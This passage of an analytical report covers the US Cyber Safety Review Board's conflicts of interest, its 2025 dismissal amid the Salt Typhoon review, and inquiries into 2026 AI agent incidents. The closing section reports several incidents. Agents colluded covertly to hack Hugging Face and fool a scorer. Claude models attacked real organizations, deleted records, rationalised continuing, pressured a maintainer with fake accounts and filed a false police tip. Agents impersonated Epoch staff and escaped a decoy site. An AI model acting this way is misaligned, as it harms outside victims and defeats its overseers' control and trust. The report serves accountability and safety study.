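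It is harder to tell whether conflicts discouraged companies from cooperating. In the Lapsus$ review, the board approached 12 victims. Six gave it information, four declined and two did not reply. The board did not publish their reasons, and fear of lawsuits could explain the refusals as easily as distrust of the members. Microsoft cooperated fully in the Exchange review, after Adkins had recused herself. Her recusal may have reassured the company, but this is only one case, and Microsoft had other reasons to cooperate.

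### Why not exclude industry altogether?

Herr replied to the critics that a board with no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it investigated, and its work would be "nearly meaningless". Senior people with up-to-date knowledge usually have jobs they do not want to leave. Part-time seats let the board use their knowledge, and their connections may make companies more likely to adopt the board's advice.

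He still thought recusal alone was not enough. He proposed that half the members work full-time and half part-time, with equal votes and a full-time chair appointed by the President. The full-time members could then support a controversial case even if the others had reasons to avoid it. When members recused themselves, the board would try to find substitutes with similar expertise. The board would also publish its recusal rules and apply them separately to the vote to open a case, the investigation and the recommendations, since a member might have a conflict at one stage but not another.

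This plan seems better than a wholly part-time board or one that excludes anyone with an industry job. For example, a substitute for Adkins might have kept some knowledge of cloud computing on the Exchange review. Herr acknowledged that the plan would not remove every conflict. Full-time members may have come from industry and may expect to go back. The plan would also cost more, although Herr wanted many more staff anyway.

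### Officials reviewing their own agencies

The board's rules required private members to act independently of their employers, whereas federal members, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, served in an official capacity and acted "on behalf of their agency or department". Officials had to follow the same ethics laws, but the published examples of conflicts concerned companies' products and members' finances. None involved an official whose agency had helped cause a failure or had responded badly to it.

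CISA's position was the most awkward because it helps protect federal civilian agencies' computers, yet its director had power over the board's members and cases. SC Media's *DHS establishes review board for cyber incidents affecting the federal government* contrasted this arrangement with the NTSB's independence.

In the Exchange case, CISA already had a team working inside the State Department and joined the response to the break-in. The FBI opened its own investigation. CISA, the FBI and the NSA then briefed the board, on which each had a seat. The White House budget office, which had set up the FedRAMP programme, also had a seat.

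The board concluded that federal security requirements did not consistently demand good handling of signing keys, and it recommended several changes to FedRAMP. But it criticized the government much more mildly than it criticized Microsoft. That may be fair, because Microsoft lost control of the key, but it may also be because people responsible for the rules helped write the findings. Herr warned that officials might hesitate to criticize their own agencies for fear of damaging their careers or working relationships.

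Recusal would be a poor solution here. So many agencies have some responsibility for federal cybersecurity that a case about government computers could require most of the officials on the board to recuse themselves. Wheeler wanted more technologists on the board, partly because she thought it had too many officials. But many technologists work for companies the board might have to investigate, so her suggestion could replace one kind of conflict with another.

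A more promising answer is to follow the NTSB, which began inside the Department of Transportation before Congress made it fully independent a few years later. Herr suggested that the board eventually become independent too. It could still work closely with CISA, as the NTSB does with the FAA, but CISA would no longer choose its members.

### Cases and seats in the administration's hands

Even a board whose members had no ties to any company or agency could avoid important subjects if the administration decided what it reviewed. For example, the White House and Homeland Security decided that the Cyber Safety Review Board would review Log4j instead of SolarWinds. Garbarino blamed the board for "ignoring the President who created it", an understandable mistake because a board that cannot choose its own cases still gets blamed for them.

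Garbarino also wrote that the process for choosing cases "appears non-existent". CISA had published its criteria, but they did little to limit the department's choice because the last one was "any other factor" that would make a review in the public interest.

The administration also controlled who sat on the board. Members served two-year terms, and in May 2024 the department added four people. One was Chris Krebs, whom Donald Trump had fired as CISA's director in 2020 (CyberScoop, *Krebs, Luber added to Cyber Safety Review Board*). Krebs was clearly qualified, but his appointment may have made the board look partisan to Trump's supporters.

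In the podcast interview that month, Stephanie Pell of Lawfare pointed out that a new administration could stop using the board, since it existed only by executive order. Silvers replied that both parties liked its work and that he expected support for a law. Eight months later the new administration dismissed the members, which halted a review of Chinese break-ins at phone companies, according to Government Executive (2025).

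Herr thought Congress should treat the board's freedom to choose cases separately from its freedom to investigate them. The board seems to have had considerable freedom to investigate, and there is no public sign that anyone in the administration changed the board's findings about Microsoft. To protect the choice of cases, Herr wanted selection to be "nearly automatic". Homeland Security's draft law would also have helped by letting members open a case themselves.

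Neither change would settle who appoints the members. Under Herr's plan, the President would still choose the chair. A law would make the board harder to close, but a President who disliked the board could appoint a weak chair or leave seats empty.

### How the NTSB uses industry knowledge

The NTSB needs help from companies too, since the firm that built an aircraft knows it best. It gets this help through what it calls the party system. After an accident, the agency invites organizations whose people or products were involved to become parties to the investigation. These might include the airline, the manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union. The NTSB chooses the parties, except for the FAA, which takes part by law.

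Parties to an NTSB investigation must send technical staff who can help, and cannot send lawyers or insurers' representatives. The technical staff join groups that each study one subject, such as the engines or the maintenance records, under an NTSB investigator. They help establish the facts and can correct technical mistakes early. A party may also submit its own view of the cause, but it takes no part in the NTSB's analysis.

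Manufacturers therefore have a lot of influence over the evidence but no vote on what it means. A manufacturer's engineer may steer investigators away from a design fault, or honestly fail to see one. The NTSB protects against this mainly by having several parties with different interests examine the same evidence, and by having its own investigators who know enough to challenge them.

Herr wanted the law to let the cyber board bring in outside experts in a similar way. He thought the board should choose them, but the department's draft gave that power to the Secretary. In the Exchange review, such a system could have let Microsoft's engineers work through the evidence alongside the investigators instead of answering rounds of written questions.

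The Cyber Safety Review Board would have had difficulty supervising the parties to an investigation because it had only a handful of staff, whereas the NTSB has hundreds. When a board has no investigators of its own, its members have to do more of the investigating, so their conflicts of interest matter more.

### The shortage of independent AI experts

These problems would probably be worse for a board that investigated AI agents. To interpret an agent's record, an investigator may need to know how the developer trained the model, what other software gave it instructions, and how the test environment was supposed to work. Most people learn these things by working for an AI developer, and they may still own shares in the company after they leave. Academic researchers may depend on developers for grants or computing time, and independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR may have to accept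 a developer's terms to see the evidence. Probably few qualified people have no such ties, though the number is hard to estimate.

Others hope to work for a developer later. Federal ethics law treats a job as a conflict when an official is negotiating for it, but does not cover a researcher who would like an offer next year and doesn't want to annoy the people who might make it. No financial disclosure form would reveal that motive.

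The cyber board's rule on competitors would also exclude many people from reviews of AI incidents. If an agent built by one major developer broke into another company's computers, employees of every other major developer would have to recuse themselves, and employees of large technology companies that have invested in those developers might have to as well. The Exchange review could lose three private members and still do good work, but a board for AI incidents might lose most of the people who understood the evidence.

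Giving each developer a seat would not help either, because their biases might not cancel out. Microsoft's competitors had good reason to describe their safeguards, which were better than Microsoft's. But if all the AI developers had the same weakness, a harsh report on one of them could lead to new rules for all, so their employees might prefer to call the incident unusual or impossible to foresee.

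The shortage is less severe for some of the work. Many of the questions would be about ordinary security, such as which passwords the agent could reach, whether the test environment was connected to the internet, and who was watching the alerts. An experienced investigator with no ties to AI companies could answer those. Specialists would mainly be needed to explain why the model acted as it did and whether the developer should have expected it.

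A version of the party system could supply some of that knowledge. The developer's engineers could explain their tools and help find the relevant records, while the board's staff drew the conclusions. This would work well for establishing what happened but less well for explaining the model's behaviour, because the engineers may be unsure themselves, and the board could easily adopt their interpretation.

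The board would therefore need at least a few full-time specialists who could question the developer's account. It would have to pay them enough to compete with AI companies, and probably bar them from joining one for some time after they left. A long ban would make them more independent but would deter some good candidates. Part-time experts could still advise on cases where they had no conflict of interest.

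The cyber board's other entry requirements would make it harder to recruit for an AI board. Its members had to be US citizens who could get a security clearance, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. Wheeler objected to the clearance rule for cyber investigators because it excluded too many capable people. Silvers defended access to secret intelligence, but he said the vast majority of the information in the first three reviews was unclassified. An AI board could reasonably require clearances only for the few people who handled classified material.

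Hiring from government would avoid some commercial ties, but not every conflict. An official who had tested a model before its release, or bought it for an agency, might later have to investigate an incident involving that model. A board for AI incidents would need a recusal rule for such cases, which the cyber board's published rules did not mention.

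## The dismissal of the board in January 2025 and its empty seats since

### The break-in at the phone companies

In the autumn of 2024, Americans learned that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into U.S. telephone networks. The group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, got into at least nine large telecommunications companies and obtained calls, text messages and records of who had contacted whom, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The victims included Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen.

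The hackers also reached the systems that phone companies use to carry out wiretaps for the police and intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) quotes a report that the hackers had access to a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. China could use such a list to learn which of its spies the United States had identified. The hackers also targeted Donald Trump, JD Vance and people around Kamala Harris.

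Federal agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group for the Salt Typhoon breaches, according to House testimony (U.S. Congress, 2025). That triggered the requirement to convene the board, so the Secretary of Homeland Security probably had little choice. Axios' *Codebook* reported in early December 2024 that the board was about to hold its first meeting on the breaches.

The department dismissed the members about six weeks later. A dismissed member told Axios that the board's investigation was still in its early stages, though some news reports describe it as well advanced by then. The member's account fits the timing better, since each earlier review had taken several months. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, said she expected any new members to have to start from scratch.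 There would be interview notes, she said, but in her experience only people who had been in the room could turn them into a report.

### The companies' fear of CISA

The review was already in some difficulty. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, the former deputy chair, said in April 2025 that some phone companies had refused to give CISA details of the break-ins because the board was part of CISA. CISA was trying to help the companies get the hackers out, so the review may have made the emergency harder to manage.

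Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the board's founding order, gave a similar account in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). He spent much of late 2024 assuring companies that CISA would not pass their information to the board without their knowledge. He was astonished that they were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the intelligence agencies than to CISA. He thought tying the board so closely to CISA was "perhaps the biggest mistake we made".

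Greene was both a senior CISA official and a member of the board during this review. The companies were being asked to trust him to keep the two jobs separate. He may well have done so, but their lawyers' worry was understandable. Verizon, one of the victims, employed Chris Novak, who had taken part in all three earlier reviews. If he was still a member, the published rules would presumably have required him to stand aside.

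Greene also thought the board should not start a review during an incident, because it would distract the people responding. This makes sense for a break-in with a clear end, but Salt Typhoon did not have one. AT&T and Verizon announced in January 2025 that they had removed the hackers, but that spring an FBI official still described "a lot of work focused on containment" in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). If the board had waited for everyone to agree that the hackers were gone, it might have waited for years.

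### The memo

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on the department's advisory committees, effective immediately. His memo did not mention the board by name. He cited the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, and told the outgoing members they were "welcome to reapply". Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) printed the memo's text.

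Chris Krebs, the CISA director Trump had fired, was the board's best-known critic of Trump, but the memo did not remove him. He had already resigned from the board, on January 18 according to his employer in TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The memo also covered so many other committees that it is hard to read it as an attack on this one. In a protest letter nine days later, Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, listed 35 of the department's active committees, including panels on commercial fishing, Great Lakes pilots and flood maps (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025).

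The department soon gave a more political reason. An unnamed senior official told reporters that the department would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against its national security mission, the President's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. The statement, as quoted in *Shifting political winds are adding a new twist* (Vasquez, 2025), includes no example involving the board.

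In February, Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, told senators that the dismissal was "a great idea". He complained that CISA had overstepped its authority and that the board was "going in the wrong direction", according to MeriTalk's *DHS nominee says Cyber Safety Review Board will be reconstituted*. His complaint seems to have been mostly about CISA, which many Republicans disliked for its work against election disinformation. The original reason for the dismissal, misuse of resources, is hard to believe. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board sacked* describes the board as a volunteer one, so removing its members can't have saved much.

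### Emptied, but not abolished

The department removed the board's members without abolishing the board. Many people, including the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026), have written that Trump disbanded it, and for practical purposes he did.

On March 12, 2025, the department announced that it was closing several of its committees that the law did not require. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* lists eight, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board but not the Cyber Safety Review Board.

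The founding order also seems to have survived. Greene noted in September 2025 that the administration had kept it while repealing other cybersecurity orders. That June, Trump had amended two other cybersecurity orders but not this one (Federal Register, 2025). CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* web page still described the board in the present tense that September.

The Secretary had to renew the board every two years, and the U.S. Code requires the renewal to be in writing. The last known charter dates from 2023, and it is unclear whether anyone has renewed the board since, so it may have legally expired. Even so, the Secretary could probably revive it under the existing order without asking Congress.

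Nextgov/FCW's sources mentioned only the non-government members leaving. The agencies with reserved seats could in principle have carried on without them, but there is no public sign that they did. The founding order did not require the Secretary to keep the other seats filled or to let the board finish work it had started.

### Was it reasonable to start again?

Two days after the memo, at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on foreign hacking, Bennie Thompson called it "a national security imperative" to finish the Salt Typhoon investigation quickly (*Unconstrained Actors*, 2025). In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin expected the dismissals to produce committees that told Trump what he wanted to hear. Bellovin had served on another of the department's committees under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and said nobody there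 had cared about members' politics.

Brookings compared the board's dismissal with the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport that January. It argued that people would have been outraged if a president had shut down the NTSB's investigation of the crash. The comparison is fair as far as the public interest goes, but the NTSB had a wreck to examine, while the board was dealing with companies that were unsure whether the hackers were still in their networks.

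Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House committee, defended the dismissal. He noted that the previous director of CISA had chosen the members, and said a new administration should be able to appoint its own, change the board's structure or decide whether a board was the best way to examine break-ins. Seven weeks earlier he had said the members had "an immense task ahead of them" on Salt Typhoon. Brian Harrell, a Homeland Security official in Trump's first term, said such changes were normal and required "ideological synergies". Representative Garbarino wanted the department to review the board's structure before naming new members.

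There was a good case for changing the board's structure, and some of the best evidence for it came from former members. Greene wanted the board out of CISA. Alperovitch wanted full-time members, more independence and subpoena power. But the department could have made changes like these while the existing members finished their review, or named replacements the day it dismissed them. If the administration had only wanted different people, it would presumably have appointed some by now. Harrell's argument is the weakest, because the board's charter told the department to choose members without regard to party, and it is hard to see how ideology is relevant to working out how hackers got into a router.

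### The senators' letter

On May 29, 2025, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin asked Kristi Noem, by then the Secretary of Homeland Security, to restore the board. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025) contains the full text of their request. The senators wrote that the dismissal had "effectively terminated" the Salt Typhoon review, and they wanted a root-cause analysis of each successful break-in. They also wrongly credited the board with investigating SolarWinds.

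The department did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter, and no public reply to the senators has come to light. Its only known promise is Edgar's from February 2025, that it would reconstitute the board "at the right time". MeriTalk noted that the department had been quiet about the board since then. By November 2026 Noem had left, Markwayne Mullin was Secretary, and the department had still not announced any new members.

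### What the public knows about Salt Typhoon

Nobody has published an account of Salt Typhoon comparable to the Exchange report. There are only news reports, official advice and statements by the companies. In December 2024, for example, CISA advised people at high risk to assume that their mobile communications could be intercepted or altered. The advice covered how people could protect themselves, but not how the hackers had got into each company or which defences would have kept them out.

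When senators asked Edgar who was now investigating Salt Typhoon, he said CISA. The agency was in a poor position to do so. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025), CISA dismissed at least 130 recently hired employees in early 2025, including some responsible for the board's Salt Typhoon review, and took them back only when a court ordered it to. CISA lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of that year (Tangermann, 2026, *Evidence Is Growing That the Massive Tech Outages Are Trump's Fault*). It was also helping the victims, which is a different job from judging what they and CISA had done wrong.

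Congress did not fill the gap either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* criticized committees for not calling government witnesses or phone company executives to explain what had happened. The committees had heard from outside experts, who could not answer members' questions because they had no first-hand knowledge of the events. Jamil Jaffer, another former member of the board, said in April 2025 that no part of the government was examining the campaign adequately (Livesay, 2025, in *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign*). Noem testified that the administration did not "necessarily know how to stop the next Salt Typhoon" (quoted by the think tank CNAS, July 2025).

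No one can say how much the board would have found. The companies were wary, the board had no subpoena power, and the hackers may have destroyed evidence. But the board began its Exchange review with many of the same handicaps and still corrected Microsoft's public account. No comparable review has tested the phone companies' statements that they had removed the hackers.

### The outages of November 2026

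Over six days in November 2026, four important American computer systems failed. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, a Newsweek article, collected the explanations:

| Organization | What failed | Its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Email, worldwide, for most of a day | A hidden defect in a July fix, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline |
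| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic control centres, which led to a nationwide halt in departures | Two sites flooded the network with data; a contractor was installing a router at one of them |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other large banks | A software bug |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

Officials did not attribute any of these failures to hackers. Some of the explanations were detailed. Microsoft disclosed that more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding at the worst point, and that its load tests missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker hardware. The FAA switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers. The NSA issued only a brief statement.

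Each organization explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account of all four. Senator Warner blamed the failures on a rush to repair flaws that AI was exposing faster than organizations could safely install the fixes. A Microsoft executive said its outage was not "an issue caused by AI tooling", which doesn't rule out Warner's explanation, because a hurried fix for a flaw that AI had found could fail without any AI tool being at fault. Large systems break fairly often, though, so four failures in a week might be a coincidence.

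Rosenzweig thought the organizations' explanations might be accurate but were self-serving, and he wanted an independent board to check them. The rest of the government had little leadership to do this. CISA had lacked a permanent director since January 2025, and the White House replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on November 19 (Scripps News, *White House replaces Sean Cairncross as national cyber director amid widespread outages*, 2026). Rosenzweig concluded that there would never be a review. He was probably too pessimistic, because the administration could still appoint a board, and members of Congress have introduced bills to create a successor.

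Even a fully staffed board might not have taken these cases. Its mandate covered accidents, but it had never reviewed one. Hanson rightly says nobody can know what it would have done. The administration would have had to assign the case, and two of the four failures were embarrassing to the government. The NSA also had a seat on the board.

The FAA failure looks like the best candidate. It grounded flights across the country, and Greene's proposed criteria for a review include serious damage to critical government services. The FAA was investigating with L3Harris, the contractor whose router it had identified, so an outside check would have had some value. Comparing all four failures would have been more ambitious. It would have resembled the Log4j review, except that the board would first have had to find out whether the failures had a common cause.

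### What would have protected the board

In early 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) urged Congress to write the board into law, partly so that it could withstand political pressure. Congress did not do so, but what happened to other bodies in 2025 suggests that a law would not have saved the board.

| Body | Protection | What happened in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Two-year terms, under an executive order | Homeland Security dismissed the members |
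| 20 of the 35 committees on Peters's list | Congress had created them | The same memo ended their memberships |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | A law, Senate confirmation and six-year terms | The White House removed the three Democrats, leaving too few members for a quorum |
| Inspectors general | A law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons | The administration fired 18 without the required notice |
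| NTSB | A law setting fixed terms and limiting the grounds for removal | The White House removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, who sued |

A law establishing the board would still have been useful. The department could close the AI board by announcement because no law required it to exist, but it would need Congress to close a committee that Congress had created. However, a law that only requires a board to exist does not keep its seats filled. The aviation security committee, created after the 1988 Pan Am bombing, had a firm basis in law and still lost its members on the same day.

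Fixed terms also do little by themselves to protect members from removal. Members of the privacy board had six-year terms, and members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had terms too. A term sets the date a member's job ends if nobody removes them first. To prevent early removal, a law has to restrict the reasons for it, and a court has to enforce that restriction.

The NTSB case shows how slow that can be. The White House removed Brown in May 2025, and he filed his lawsuit on June 4, according to a letter from Warner, Merkley and colleagues (2025). Even a member who eventually wins such a case may miss the investigation. A restriction on removal might still make an administration hesitate, because it would have to defend its reasons in public. The inspectors general are a discouraging example, though, because the law already required reasons for removing them and the administration did so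 without giving Congress the required notice.

If the board had been moved out of Homeland Security, Huffman's memo would not have applied to it, but the President could still have removed its members, as he did at the privacy board and the NTSB, both independent agencies. The main benefit would have been to reassure companies such as the phone carriers.

A separate budget would not have prevented the members' dismissal, but it might have protected the staff when CISA cut its workforce. The department could still have withheld the money. The House Democrats who described the cuts at CISA complained that another part of the department was withholding money Congress had already approved.

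None of these features would have reliably prevented the dismissal, but a permanent staff of investigators would probably have done the most to help the investigation survive it. Losing Brown did not stop the NTSB's investigations, because its career investigators could carry on without him. The cyber board's members did much of the work themselves, and what they had learned in interviews left with them. A low quorum would help too, though a president could still keep only the members he liked.

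Early publication would be another safeguard. If the cyber board had followed the NTSB's timetable for preliminary reports, it would have published one on Salt Typhoon in early January 2025, about two weeks before the memo. The report might have been thin, since the phone companies were still fighting the hackers and much of the evidence was sensitive, but it would have remained public after the board was dismissed.

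## Investigations of AI agent incidents in 2026

The United States had no working review board, so each inquiry into the AI agent incidents of 2026 was a one-off. Most of the incidents happened during tests. AI developers check how well a new model can hack before they release it, and they often switch off its safeguards to see its full ability.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a test environment, but hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached private records and code. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21.

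OpenAI then invited the evaluator METR to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. It was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

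OpenAI at first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR explained the attack differently. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the exercise requires, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the passing answer to any exercise, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

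OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Better protection for the answers would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

### The terms of METR's access

OpenAI set the period METR could study, June 26 to July 13, and the two agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid anything, how they cooperated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour.

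The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The dates also excluded activity that OpenAI had publicly disclosed. OpenAI had said that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13.

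METR could describe its terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

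METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. After OpenAI commented on the drafts, METR made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their editorial decisions, but they stood by their findings.

The evidence improved during the investigation. METR initially had two days on site and about 285 agent records, which showed what each agent was told, wrote in its reasoning and did. OpenAI selected these records by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied about 1,300 records in all, along with the contents of the message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. To check for missing evidence, the team chose 100 messages at random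 and looked for the action that posted each one. The team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. METR therefore could not rerun it to see what would have changed its behaviour.

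The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the team had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. The model made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and its analysis often favored the agents. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out.

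Commenters on the web version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thanked the team and criticized OpenAI. One thought the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" and wanted companies to grant "NTSB-level access". Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice.

The complaint about scope is fair, because METR had three people on site for six days, far less than participants in the Harvard workshop had thought a deep investigation would need. But the report was independent in some respects. METR changed the explanation of the attack and published details that reflect badly on OpenAI.

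### Anthropic's changing explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24, it had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. All three break-ins happened during exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. By then it had managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

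Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure", meaning a fault in the test setup, than to a failure of the models. It said Claude had attacked real computers because it believed they were part of the exercise. On September 9, the company published a longer assessment and withdrew much of this explanation.

| Model | July report | September assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
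| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of data | It also deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package because it believed it was in a simulation | It still attacked when Anthropic reran the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
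| An internal research model | Stopped on its own once it realized the target was real | In most reruns it carried on, so stopping may have been "a lucky outcome" |

Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It attributed the behavior to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The reruns are the best evidence for this explanation because they changed one thing at a time. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity but described that evidence as weak. It looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the models' training and did not find a single root cause.

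The correction on the third model is especially useful because anyone who relied on the July report would have been reassured by what may have been chance. In that report, Anthropic noted that its most recent model was the one that stopped, and said this gave it "cautious optimism".

The company corrected itself in six weeks, much faster than Microsoft corrected its blog post about the stolen key, and without pressure from a government board. It did face some outside pressure, since it was already arranging for METR to review the same incidents.

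Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. Staff found the missed runs in August while collecting records for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and reported finding nothing else as serious.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It gives METR eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and covers records from outside the dates of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR.

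On October 9, Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the practical effects were minimal.

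Anthropic named none of the organizations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. These are good reasons, but without the names it is hard for anyone else to check the claim that the effects were minimal. One of the sites was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders, to which Claude had sent a false tip in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026).

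### The replay experiment in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in one of its own tests in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on July 28 that unusual data was leaving its research systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI made the incident public on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

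AISI looked at 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and found 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet, according to a passage from its technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. In the worst instance, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

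In August AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as saying that the evidence so far was mixed. On October 23 AISI published a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, in which researchers replayed the scenario with the model and varied what they told it. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately about such an attack, the same model often said that it would be harmful.

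If the model had attacked only because it took the person for a fictional character, this information should have made it attack less. The result is therefore evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but it isn't conclusive, because a replay has no real victim and the model might treat the warning as part of the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

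The result broadly agrees with Anthropic's reruns of its own incident, except that in those reruns Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's statement about a real person also sounds unambiguous, but it did not have that effect. The two exercises differed in other ways too, and finding out which difference mattered would require running both with the same wording.

AISI was investigating its own test, but it doesn't sell the model and had little reason to protect it. Anthropic also published an assessment of the AISI incident in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organizations had different interests, but neither excused the model.

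### What affected organizations learned

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach in August, and the government heard about it in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported the case in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

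The first delay suggests that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough, while the second happened after it knew. A rule that set a reporting threshold and a deadline might have shortened the second delay but not the first. Until September, only OpenAI could investigate, so it controlled the scope, the records and the timing. The public still does not know why the agent went to the portal, who at OpenAI knew in August, or why they waited. Microsoft's customers were in a similar position in 2023.

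The research organization Epoch AI was much better placed when agents targeted its website in October. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, was running the agents. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Trajectory had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist, tried to access hidden parts of it, and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but the agents twice recognized the copy and returned to the real one.

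Epoch AI and Trajectory both published reports on November 13. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three separate events and says the agents reached no private data. Epoch could see what arrived at its site, while Trajectory knew the agents' instructions and who was supervising them. Each organization decided what its own report would cover, but readers could compare the two.

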